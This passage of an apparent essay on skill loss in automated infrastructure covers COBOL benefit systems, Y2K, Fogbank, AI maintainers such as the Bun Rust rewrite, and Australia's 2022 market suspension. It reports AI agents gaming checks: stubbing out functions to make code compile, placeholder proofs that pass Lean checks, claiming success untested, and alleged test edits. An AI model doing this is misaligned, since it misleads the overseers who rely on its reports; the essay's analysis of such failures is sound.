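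Navarrete calculates that the gap in spending came to at least 40 billion dollars for April to July 2020 alone. That is nearly a tenth of the 430 billion dollars that the 600-dollar supplement added to spending in all states over the same months, according to an estimate he cites from other economists. It is a lot to attribute to 2 extra late payments in every 100, even if many more people had trouble filing. The results by income are mixed too. Spending by the richest quarter of households showed no clear effect, as expected, since few of them lost their jobs. But spending by the poorest quarter showed no clear effect either, although Navarrete notes that the estimate for this group is imprecise.

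By comparison, Navarrete estimates that all 28 states could have modernised their systems for less than 500 million dollars. This figure assumes that every state would pay about the 16.5 million dollars in Wisconsin's contract and stay within budget, which seems optimistic given what GAO has found about federal projects. But if he is roughly right about the losses, the work would have been worth doing even at ten times the cost.

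### COBOL or neglect

COBOL can do anything a newer language can, and Navarrete does not blame it for the whole difference. States that still used it often had other problems, such as confusing websites that did not work on phones. Route Fifty's *What crashing COBOL systems reveal about applications maintenance* (2020), an opinion article, defends the old mainframes as reliable and blames states for failing to maintain the code that ran on them.

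Florida supports this view, since replacing its COBOL system with one in a newer language did not guarantee a working system. The new system crashed too, and the state told people to use an outdated web browser before it turned to paper applications.

Lack of money was part of the problem, but probably not all of it. An earlier GAO report, which Navarrete cites, found that states struggled to fund modernisation and to run old and new systems side by side. But Florida and North Carolina, whose benefits were among the least generous, had modernised, while the more generous California and New Jersey had not. If stinginess were the main cause, we would expect the least generous states to have the oldest software.

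COBOL was probably more a sign of postponed maintenance than a cause of the delays. The states lacked people who understood their particular programs and could change them quickly and safely. Translating the code into a newer language, as some AI tools now do, would not by itself have given them that understanding.

### The year 2000 repair

In the late 1990s, organisations around the world repaired a great deal of old code on time. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would have read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. A pension program could have calculated the age of a person born in 1930 as minus 30. Staff searched their programs for dates, corrected the code and tested it on machines with the clocks set forward. Few important services failed when the date arrived.

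Several conditions helped the Y2K repairs. Nobody could postpone the deadline, and every organisation had the same one, so managers could ask for money without admitting to a special failing. Programmers knew what the fault was and could search for it. Many of the people who had written the programs in the 1960s and 1970s were still working or had only recently retired. Money was available. The US government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and the research company Gartner estimated a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion, though nobody audited that figure. A congressional subcommittee published grades for each federal agency, which made it embarrassing to fall behind.

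People still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was wasted, because countries, schools and small businesses that had done little suffered few serious problems and could fix things as they broke. Defenders of the repair reply that those places and organizations depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected elsewhere.

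Staff took months to notice that a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, was miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. It gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The dispute over whether systems needed repair in advance is unlikely to be settled, because no large bank left its systems unrepaired for comparison. Both sides may be right about different systems. Waiting for errors to appear was reasonable for a school timetable, where a mistake would be obvious, harmless and quick to fix, but it would have been reckless for a bank's accounts or a national pension system.

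The Y2K repair also left work for later. Many teams kept two-digit years and changed their programs to read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. This was quick and cheap, but someone had to remember to update the code again before that range ended.

An organisation that runs an automated allocator is unlikely to have the advantages that helped with the year 2000 fault, whose date and form were known years before it could do harm. If a welfare formula has started to underpay one group, nobody knows what to search for, and no deadline forces managers to pay for the search. The programmers available in 1999 were also 20 years older when the states needed them in 2020.

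### Fogbank

Factories can lose skills as well. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until about 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again to extend the life of the W76.

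By then, most of the people who had made Fogbank were gone. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, reports that staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new facility that met modern safety rules. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed one of the missing impurities. The original workers had apparently introduced it without knowing that it mattered, so the records included no instruction to preserve it. The team changed the process to make the product less pure, and the NNSA approved the new process in 2008.

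GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts the cost of the production problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. GAO blames poor management for much of this. The NNSA knew it lacked the necessary knowledge and had a sensible plan to build the new facility early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider developing a substitute material. But it opened the facility about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as planned and left the substitute until late in the project. Practice in the pilot plant might have revealed the purity problem sooner.

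GAO also wrote that the agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material" because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The NNSA denied this in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe and had faced only the usual difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, though it admitted that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. The denial is hard to accept, because if a team follows a recipe and the product lacks an essential ingredient, the recipe was incomplete.

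Programmers who replace an old allocator could make the same mistake. Suppose a payment program has always rounded amounts in an odd way, and another program relies on that rounding. A programmer who switches to standard rounding could break the second program, even though the new code matches the official specification better.

### What records leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers to argue that a country could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The designers had equations, computer simulations and the results of past tests, but they also relied on judgement about which simplifications were safe and which differences from a tested design mattered. They had developed this judgement by working for years with experienced colleagues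 and comparing their predictions with real explosions.

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so new designers could no longer learn from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the experienced designers retired without passing on their judgement, nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". Later generations could build them again, but they would have to reinvent much of the craft instead of following instructions.

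Part of their evidence came from the early bomb programmes. Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies, and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Both countries still took longer than Los Alamos to build their first bomb. The delay fits the argument, but both countries also had less money and were recovering from a devastating war, and Soviet scientists at first had little uranium.

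An American experiment in the 1960s suggests a limit to the argument. Officials asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and after about three years they produced a design that experts considered workable. Unlike the first designers, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also did not have to build it, whereas the trouble with Fogbank arose in manufacturing.

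Better records would help, provided people know they exist. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads from 1952 to 1989. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plant's staff documented everything, unlike the makers of Fogbank. After the plant closed, the documents went into boxes in a vault, and people nearly forgot about them.

### The Astute submarines

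Britain had a similar problem with nuclear submarines. For decades its designers and shipbuilders moved from one class of submarine to the next and taught newcomers as they went. After the Cold War, the government cut military spending, and a long gap opened between designing and building the Vanguard class and starting the next class, the Astute. In a 2011 study for the Ministry of Defence, RAND found that design and building skills had declined during the gap, which made the Astute submarines more expensive and slower to build.

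The ministry also cut its own professional staff and transferred responsibilities to private companies that were not ready for them. It expected three-dimensional design software to reduce working hours and costs. That expectation proved unfounded, and such software is less useful to an organisation that has lost many of its experienced designers.

RAND criticises the ministry for not foreseeing how the gap in submarine building would affect skills, and for leaving the cost of rebuilding them out of its budget and schedule. It does not conclude that Britain should have kept building submarines just to avoid the gap. If the ministry had foreseen the effect, it could have compared the cost of rebuilding the skills with the cost of keeping a small design team at work. A society that automates a skilled job faces the same choice between keeping a few people in practice and rebuilding the skill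 later.

Britain could not solve the problem alone. In 2003 the government renegotiated the contract, and Electric Boat, an American company that builds nuclear submarines, sent experienced staff to help at the British shipyard in Barrow. The first Astute entered service in 2010, about five years later than planned. Electric Boat could help because the United States had kept designing submarines, the American and British designs were similar enough for that experience to be useful, and a 1958 agreement let the two countries share nuclear secrets.

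### If nobody else has kept the skill

The makers of Fogbank had no equivalent of Electric Boat. Their records were incomplete, but they had old warheads that contained the original material, so they knew what a successful product looked like. They had laboratories full of experts in related fields and enough money to try again when the first attempt failed. They also had time, because the existing W76 warheads stayed in service as a fallback during the delay.

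An agency that had to rebuild a failed allocator might have some of these advantages. Old records of inputs and results would serve the same purpose as the old warheads, because engineers could run past cases through the new program and compare the answers. This would help them find quirks like the odd rounding, but it would also reproduce any old injustice unless someone checked whether the past results had been right. Without those records, engineers could still write a new allocator from the law and general knowledge, but they would learn what they had missed only when people complained.

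There would be less time to repair an automated system that allocates critical resources. The Navy could wait a year for its refurbished warheads, but an unemployed person may not be able to wait ten weeks for rent money, and a power grid can collapse within seconds.

Help from abroad, like mutual aid between companies, depends on someone else still having the skill. Britain and the United States had separate shipyards and budgets, so one could lose its submarine skills while the other kept them. If 20 countries relied on one company to maintain the systems that dispatch their electricity and that company closed, all 20 would need the same few experts at once, as the American states did when they looked for COBOL programmers in the same month.

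## Tests of AI systems as maintainers

If an AI system could do the work of those few experts, all 20 countries could use it at once. This is a serious reply to the pessimists. On this view, people will forget how their systems work, but this would not matter if machines could read, repair and rewrite any program, because nobody would need to learn COBOL again.

To maintain the systems that allocate critical resources, AI systems would have to find faults, fix them, keep a program in good condition through many changes, and explain it to the people accountable for it. There is fairly strong evidence that they can find and fix faults, but weaker evidence that they can do the rest.

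### Finding and fixing security flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and patch security flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that the systems had to work without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They also found some flaws that nobody had planted.

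| Flaws in the final | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in programs written in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in programs written in Java | 12 | 11 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 86 percent of the planted flaws in the final and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

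CyberScoop reported that the teams patched none of the real flaws in C, which is hard to explain. They did about as well on planted flaws in C as on those in Java, and they patched some real flaws in Java, so neither the language nor the difficulty of real flaws explains the result on its own. There were only six real flaws in C, and the maintainers of one of the programs had already patched its flaw themselves. The result still matters because much infrastructure software is written in C.

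DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of about 152 dollars per successful task, which includes tasks that only demonstrated a flaw. The teams spent 359,000 dollars in total on computing and AI models, or about 6,600 dollars for each of the 54 different flaws they patched. That is cheap for fixing a security flaw in a power company's software, and an agency using one system might pay less because the total includes a lot of duplicated work.

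The systems remained useful after the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android and Linux.

Security flaws suit this kind of contest because people largely agree on what counts as a flaw. If an input crashes a program or gives an attacker control of it, the program is wrong whatever its purpose, and a machine can confirm the fault by entering the same input again. An allocator can pay a family too little without crashing, so someone has to compare the payment with what the family is legally owed. The contest did not test whether AI could make that comparison.

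### Translating Bun in 11 days

Some of the contest's patches were only one line long, but an old system may need a complete rewrite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that AI carried out in 11 days. Bun runs and builds other software, and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Before the rewrite, it consisted largely of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers had to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so often made Bun crash or leak memory. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes.

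Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so his account is an employee's description of his company's product.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns of code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. As many as 64 copies worked at once. When Sumner saw a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. One such problem arose when he asked Claude to get the code to compile (to turn into a program the computer could run). Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do what the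 original functions were meant to do.

The work would have cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that without AI, three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year and could not have fixed other problems in that time, so the team would never have attempted it. He writes that until recently, a project like Bun could not reverse its choice of programming language. If other organisations can do the same work, AI will have weakened lock-in to programming languages.

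In the sum based on Collingridge's criteria, AI like this could greatly reduce *r*, the time to fix a mistake, and *c*, the cost of the fix. It would not by itself reduce *d*, the time before anyone notices the mistake. If a welfare formula underpays people for ten years before anyone notices, *d* accounts for most of the harm.

The translation also depended on Bun's tests, which are written in a third language, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On one operating system, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. At Bun's cost per line, translating the 8.6 million lines of Wisconsin's unemployment program would cost about 2.6 million dollars, roughly a sixth of the state's modernisation contract. But an agency without such tests would have to write them first, which would require knowing what the program should pay.

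Even these tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and then stopped working), all of which the team has fixed. One came from a placeholder in the new code, 64, that somebody should have replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but some real projects reached the limit. Reaching it could also trigger an old error that Claude had copied from the Zig version. A wrong limit in an electricity dispatcher can go unnoticed in the same way.

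### How the translation has held up

Anthropic began using the Rust version in its own programming tool, Claude Code, in June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison checked his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public, which supports Sumner's account. Willison (2026) calls the evidence "convincing".

Sumner announced the public release for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August after several missed dates, which Piirainen lists in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In its release notes, Bun (2026) claims more than 2,900 fixed issues and up to 35 percent less memory use. These figures cover all the team's work since the previous major version, including a new way of managing memory, so they do not measure the benefit of the translation.

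The software company Prisma runs the Rust version in its hosting service and found that it behaved better there than the old release and was easier to contribute to. But the company said people still needed to review the translated code and audit its "unsafe" parts, where the compiler does not enforce all of Rust's memory rules. These parts made up about 4 percent of the code in July. Piirainen thinks they undermine the reason for the translation, and suggests that the team could have put the same AI effort into improving the Zig code. Nobody has tried that, so the two approaches can't be compared.

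Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also say the team changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any tests, but this does not rule out changing some. There can be good reasons to change a test. For example, one test failed because the Rust version could read a deeply nested file that the test expected it to reject. But somebody has to decide whether a failed test reveals an error or an improvement, and a maintainer that can edit the tests can also hide its errors.

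In October the team was still fixing bugs and adding features. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports 166 more fixed issues. So far, the team has been able to change the code, despite the fear that nobody could after such a fast translation. But the translated program is only five months old, and its original creator still leads the work.

### Many changes in a row

A maintainer also has to make a long series of changes without breaking what already works. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-CI*, using the histories of 68 real software projects. They chose 100 pairs of versions, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart, and had AI agents develop the older version towards the newer one in up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent examined which of the newer version's tests still failed and wrote a short list of requirements, and another changed the code.

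The score after each round is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀)

where *n* is the number of tests the program now passes, *n*₀ is the number it passed at the start and *n** is the number the newer version passes. If a program starts at 100, the newer version passes 150 and the agents reach 130, the score is 0.6. If the agents do damage and *n* falls below *n*₀, the formula divides by *n*₀ instead, so a fall to 90 scores −0.1. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, which penalises agents whose early work makes later changes harder. Some companies' models dropped in the ranking when Chen and colleagues increased that weight, and others rose. An agency that chose a maintainer by its first few repairs might therefore choose badly.

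Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, and only two finished more than half without one. For 12 of the models, regressions tended to become more common in later rounds, though individual regressions often affected fewer tests. The agents' requirements came from tests written for the finished program, which gave them help that real maintainers, such as those at a welfare agency, don't have.

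Chen and colleagues also compared the AI's code with human code on tasks the models had solved. Most models did better than people on surface rules, such as those for naming and line length, but all 20 models did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for how complicated the logic is. The index is crude, but the result fits Lehman's law of increasing complexity. An AI maintainer could accumulate technical debt quickly while producing code that looks tidy.

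Larger changes are also harder for AI agents. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives agents tasks that can combine several proposed changes to a program, then runs an average of 793 tests per task to check that what worked before still works. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 21 percent of these tasks, compared with 65 percent of the single repairs in an older test called SWE-bench Verified.

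*Multi-step SWE* by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tests agents on tasks in which they must build on their own earlier work. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as moving a program to the next version of a programming language, and each request has a time limit of two to four hours. An agent solves a task only if it completes every request. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 18.5 percent of attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model.

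These figures understate how well the models perform individual steps. The average task has about eight steps, and an agent with an 82 percent chance of completing each one would complete all eight only about 20 percent of the time. A single failed step also ruins the attempt in this test, whereas real maintainers can go back and correct a mistake. But small error rates add up over decades. A maintainer that made one change a month for thirty years and got 99 percent of them right would still make three or four mistakes.

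Some failures in coding tests are caused by flaws in the tests themselves. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 review of the original SWE-bench, in which OpenAI's annotators flagged 38 percent of sampled tasks for unclear instructions and 61 percent for tests that might reject correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by basing each step on an existing specification or program and having experts review it twice.

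The scores are also likely to rise. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always did better than its older ones, with larger gains among models released in 2026. A pass rate from 2026 is therefore weak evidence about who could maintain an electricity dispatcher in 2050.

### Checking the repair

Someone would still need to check the work of more capable maintainers. Zeng and colleagues found that when agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. An official who relied on such a report would wrongly believe that the repair had worked.

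Reading all the code is often impractical. The translation of Bun added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old, but he also relied on checking that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching discrepancies. The volume has grown since. Piirainen counted 15,800 changes from Bun's main bot in one month and 790 from Sumner, with more than 5,000 proposed changes still open.

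Reviewers also need knowledge that isn't in the code. Rohde points out that a change can pass nearby tests and still break something elsewhere. In the METR trial he cites, experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They could recognise bad suggestions because they knew their own projects. The experiment on learning a new library suggested that programmers who have always let AI write the code may be worse at recognising them.

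Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the structure of the old program. This made human review easier, because anyone who understood the Zig code could understand the Rust code. A complete redesign might have produced a better program, but the team would have had to learn it from scratch. An agency that wants to keep control of its allocator could reasonably prefer a close translation.

Jun-Yong Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay calling for more support for mathematics, gives a reason for caution about replacing human review with formal proofs, whose steps a computer can check. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years. One research team had an automated system translate the argument into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but the system lacked some of the necessary mathematics. It filled the gap with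 placeholders that passed the automatic checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming two of the deepest results it needed.

Like the stubs in Bun, the placeholders let the AI satisfy a check without doing the work the check was supposed to guarantee. In both cases, people with the relevant knowledge noticed because they looked. Jun-Yong Park concludes that formal verification uses up human expertise instead of replacing it. He still wants AI systems to state their most important claims in a form that machines can check, but a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question.

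### What people still need to know

People can check some allocators without understanding any code. Suppose a repair to a welfare program causes it to underpay 1 percent of households. If caseworkers who know the benefit rules thoroughly calculate the correct payments for 300 randomly chosen households by hand, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one underpaid household. An agency could keep this ability at modest cost even if it let its programming skills fade.

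This would not work for electricity dispatch, because nobody can calculate the best output of hundreds of power stations by hand in five minutes. The operator would need a second program for comparison, which can be the old version if the aim is to preserve what the system does. Bun's team used this method for a new tool that finds errors in code. The tool passed all 51,210 official tests, but the team did not consider that enough, so it deliberately misconfigured 72 software projects and compared the tool's error messages with those of the original.

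The old version is much less useful as a check if it was wrong, because a faithful translation would copy the error and comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal it. To correct a wrong ranking of network limits, somebody has to decide which limit matters more and describe cases in which the new program should give a different answer. AI could help find such cases, and it may become good at spotting conflicts between a program and the written rules. But someone with the authority to set the goal still has to say whether the new answer is what they want.

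AI therefore does more to keep systems maintained than to keep them correctable. A society might safely lose many of its programmers if it kept enough people who understood what each allocator was supposed to do and could test whether it did. This group would be smaller than the one needed today and could cost less to train. But these people, like a dispatcher's manual skills, would be easy to cut to save money, because the system would run from day to day without them.

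### When the repairer fails too

A second AI system is most useful as a reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1 percent get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10 percent get past both, the same as with one reviewer. For copies of one model, the share is probably somewhere in between. The copies of Claude that reviewed Bun caught serious errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice, but 19 regressions still got past them and the tests. A reviewer from another company would probably be more independent, but not completely, because companies train their models on much of the same material.

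An AI maintainer can also become unavailable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Fable, the model used for the rewrite, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. A foreign electricity operator that relied on such a model could suddenly lose its maintainer because of a decision unrelated to electricity. A model that the operator could run on its own computers would be safer in this respect, even if it was less capable.

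Bun and Claude also depend on each other. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Claude now does much of Bun's maintenance. If a faulty update to Bun stopped Claude Code from starting, the engineers would lose one of their main repair tools just when they needed it. They could go back to an earlier version, including the last one written in Zig, so the danger is small as long as those versions still work. An agency that deleted its old allocator after an AI translated it would not have that option.

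If all 20 countries used the same AI maintainer, they would no longer compete for a few human experts, but they could all receive the same error. The model might, for example, misinterpret their shared technical standard and change all 20 dispatchers accordingly. Today an engineer who suspects a mistake can compare her country's results with a neighbour's. After such a change, both sets of results would contain the same mistake, so the comparison would seem to confirm that hers were right.

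## Cases in which people had to take over from the machine

If an AI maintainer put the same error into 20 countries' electricity dispatch systems, staff in each country would have to step in until somebody removed it. People have already had to step in for other automated systems, though usually in one country or company at a time. In one of the best-documented cases, in June 2022, the Australian dispatch engine received more orders from its operators than it could satisfy.

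### How the dispatch engine sets a price

The engine that chooses which power stations run also sets a price every five minutes. According to the University of Queensland, the most expensive offer needed to meet demand sets the price in each region, and every generator the engine selects receives that price. Suppose plant A offers 300 megawatts (MW) at $20 per megawatt-hour and plant B offers 200 MW at $80. If customers need 400 MW, the engine runs A at 300 MW and B at 100 MW. B supplies the last megawatt, so both plants earn $80 per megawatt-hour.

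Now suppose the operators order A to run at 300 MW and B at 150. The orders add up to 450 MW, but customers are using only 400, so no solution can satisfy both orders and match demand. Engineers call such an interval *over-constrained*. Someone could cut B to 100 MW, which would leave the price at $80. Or they could leave B at 150 and cut A to 250. A would then have spare capacity to supply the next megawatt, and the price would fall to $20. Which order they relax therefore changes how much every generator earns.

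A real grid has hundreds of generating units and many network limits, so such conflicts are much harder to resolve. AEMO's software first tries to relax the limits. If that fails, staff have to resolve the conflict offline. According to AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), they normally do this for one or two intervals a year, but had not needed to in the 12 months before June 2022.

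### Why generators withdrew

In the winter of 2022, coal suppliers delivered less than they had promised and gas prices reached record highs. By 14 June, breakdowns and maintenance had put about 6,600 MW of large generating units out of service, equal to around a fifth of maximum winter demand.

A rule meant to protect buyers then made the shortage worse. If a region's five-minute prices add up to more than a set threshold over seven days, AEMO has to cap the price at $300 per megawatt-hour. The threshold was $1,359,100, equivalent to an average price of about $674. Prices exceeded it in Queensland on 12 June and in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia the next day. At the time, gas in Victoria's wholesale market cost up to $40 per gigajoule. A plant that burned 10 gigajoules for each megawatt-hour could therefore spend $400 on fuel to generate electricity that sold for $300.

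Generators responded by offering less capacity. The energy regulator, the AER, interviewed their employees and examined emails and recorded phone calls. It accepted that some may have had good reason to withdraw capacity, because they were short of fuel and wanted to save it for peak periods. It was less persuaded that the fear of running at a loss justified withdrawing, since generators could claim compensation. Several generators appeared to have had "little to no regard" for the wider system, but the market rules did not require them to offer the capacity they had.

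In its *statement on june energy crisis*, the Australian Energy Council, the generators' industry body, blames the cap for seriously interfering with the market. The council dates the cap to 15 June, but AEMO imposed it two or three days earlier. The cap can't explain everything, because generators began changing their offers on 10 June, before it applied anywhere, though some may have been anticipating it. The rule-maker has since doubled the cap to $600.

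### More orders than the engine could satisfy

AEMO can order a generator to make capacity available, which it calls a *direction*. It directed 260 MW on 12 June 2022, 3,544 MW on 13 June and 4,945 MW on 15 June. It expected that without these directions and other emergency measures, supply would at times fall short by as much as a third of peak winter demand, according to AEMO's *June 2022 series of events and reports*.

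Control-room staff and planners asked generators what their plants could do, worked out the directions largely by hand, and entered them into the engine as extra constraints. The number of intervals that the software could not resolve rose to about 200 of the 864 in three days, or just under a quarter, and at times the share reached half. Staff could not resolve so many conflicts by hand.

They could not produce a price, which made little practical difference because the $300 cap would have applied anyway. But the rules also required AEMO to work out what the price would have been without the cap or the directions, and to add that figure to the seven-day sum. In the example above, suppose plant B withdraws its offer and the operators order it to supply 100 MW. Without the order, the grid would have been 100 MW short, so the price added to the sum is the maximum the rules allowed, $15,100.

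In New South Wales, the calculated price reached that maximum in 56 percent of intervals between the first cap and the suspension. These prices kept the sum above the threshold, so the cap stayed in place. The cap gave generators a reason to stay out of the market, which forced AEMO to issue more directions. By 15 June, the sum for Queensland exceeded $9.7 million, about seven times the threshold. AEMO concluded that it could no longer run the market under the rules, and suspended it that afternoon. Prices then came from a published schedule based on prices from four weeks earlier.

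The engine kept running throughout. AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022) describes central dispatch as "fully operational", and AEMO continued to send instructions electronically. People decided which directed plants should run and how much they should produce, but the engine still balanced supply and demand every five minutes. Because people overrode the engine without replacing it, this case is weak evidence about whether staff could run the grid without it.

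### Overriding the engine

Staff had to learn how to override the engine as they went. At first they entered limits on individual plants, but the engine broke those limits when the plants were needed to protect the network or maintain reserves. From around 16 June, staff mostly used a type of constraint intended for plants that fail to follow instructions. This constraint makes the engine take a plant's current output as given and set the output of the other plants around it.

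They also had to plan further ahead than the engine did. Australia's market has no day-ahead stage (Katona, Nikitopoulos and Schlögl, 2023, *A price mechanism survey of the Australian National Electricity Market*). Plant owners normally decide how much coal to burn today and how much to save, and their offers reflect that decision. Once the owners had withdrawn their offers, a team at AEMO had to schedule plants for the next 24 hours. One day, when it expected little wind, the team used extra coal because it expected much more wind the day after.

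AEMO did not have to cut off any customers against their will, though it came close. On 13 June, the power flowing from New South Wales to Queensland exceeded the secure limit for about an hour. At 6 a.m., AEMO had started ordering Queensland plants to produce more, but many did not begin to increase their output until almost 7. Four days later, demand rose faster than AEMO had forecast, and too few plants were available to correct the imbalance. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 49.79, just above the permitted minimum of 49.75.

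The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) issued 483 notices about directions in two weeks, 110 of them on 17 June. AEMO judged its own performance favourably, and the Australian Energy Regulator also found that AEMO and the generators had worked together closely and communicated well.

### Bringing the market back

Conditions improved as power stations returned to service and the extreme prices dropped out of the seven-day sum. The last price caps ended at 4 a.m. on 23 June. AEMO had run the engine's pricing in parallel for the previous 24 hours, and it then resumed using those prices while keeping the market suspended.

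Under the process in AEMO's *Lifting Market Suspension* (2022), staff then had to watch the market for at least another 24 hours. They could lift the suspension only if they could manage the remaining directions, the engine could produce prices, and another suspension within a day was unlikely. The market resumed at 2 p.m. on 24 June, nine days after the suspension.

The return exposed a fault in other software. On the morning of 23 June, AEMO published prices of zero for the services that keep the grid's frequency steady, even though the engine had calculated the right ones. The program that copied prices into the market database malfunctioned when the market was suspended but the engine was setting prices. Staff warned the market at 7:11 and had found the cause by 8:30.

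AEMO took a few hours to correct the prices, and replaced those from 8 a.m. onwards. The rules allow it to correct a price only within 30 minutes of publishing it, so four hours of zero prices had to stand. AEMO admits that even the corrections it made did not follow the proper procedure, though it considers them consistent with the aims of the rules.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the operators' own control systems to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers had been inside the companies' computer networks for months. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that let operators control substations remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through.

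Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer. Two months later, an American government alert reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

The companies recovered quickly because the breakers still worked without a computer and the crews knew how to operate them. A utility that removed its hand controls to save money would lose this fallback. But closing a breaker is much simpler than deciding how much each power station should produce. Ukraine's power stations and national grid operator were still working, so the crews only had to reconnect customers to a supply that others were balancing.

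### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A severe winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas 2022, and every large airline cancelled flights. Most recovered within a few days, but Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights by the end of the month, disrupting travel for more than two million passengers.

Southwest used software to reassign crews after disruptions. A storm displaced so many pilots and flight attendants that the software could not keep up, and the airline lost track of where many of them were. Crews had to report their location by phone, and some waited on hold for hours. Schedulers tried to match crews to aircraft by hand. Southwest's managers said the schedulers would make good progress until another disruption undid their work.

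These schedulers still knew how to do their job, but they could not do it fast enough. Suppose a storm displaces 120 crews an hour and staff can reassign 100. The backlog grows by 20 crews an hour. If the airline operates only a third of its flights, perhaps 40 crews an hour need a new assignment, and the backlog shrinks by 60 an hour.

Southwest did something similar. For several days it flew about a third of its schedule while it moved crews and aircraft into position, and on 30 December it returned to nearly normal operations. It needed no one's permission to do this, but its passengers bore much of the harm. A year later, the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty.

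### An accounting firm that could no longer do the work

Staff in Australia, in Ukraine and at Southwest still knew the work they had to take over, but most of the accountants at a Finnish firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) did not. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies. From 2008 to 2015, it used a specialised program to track how clients' buildings, cars and machines lost value. The program did not allocate a critical resource, but the firm is a rare example of an organisation that withdrew its automation and had to manage without it.

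The work is difficult because Finnish accounting rules and tax rules treat this loss of value, called depreciation, differently, and an accountant has to track the differences for years. The program did this automatically, filled in the tax form and drafted answers to questions the tax office might ask. One accountant recalled copying and pasting those answers. The accountants had largely stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them.

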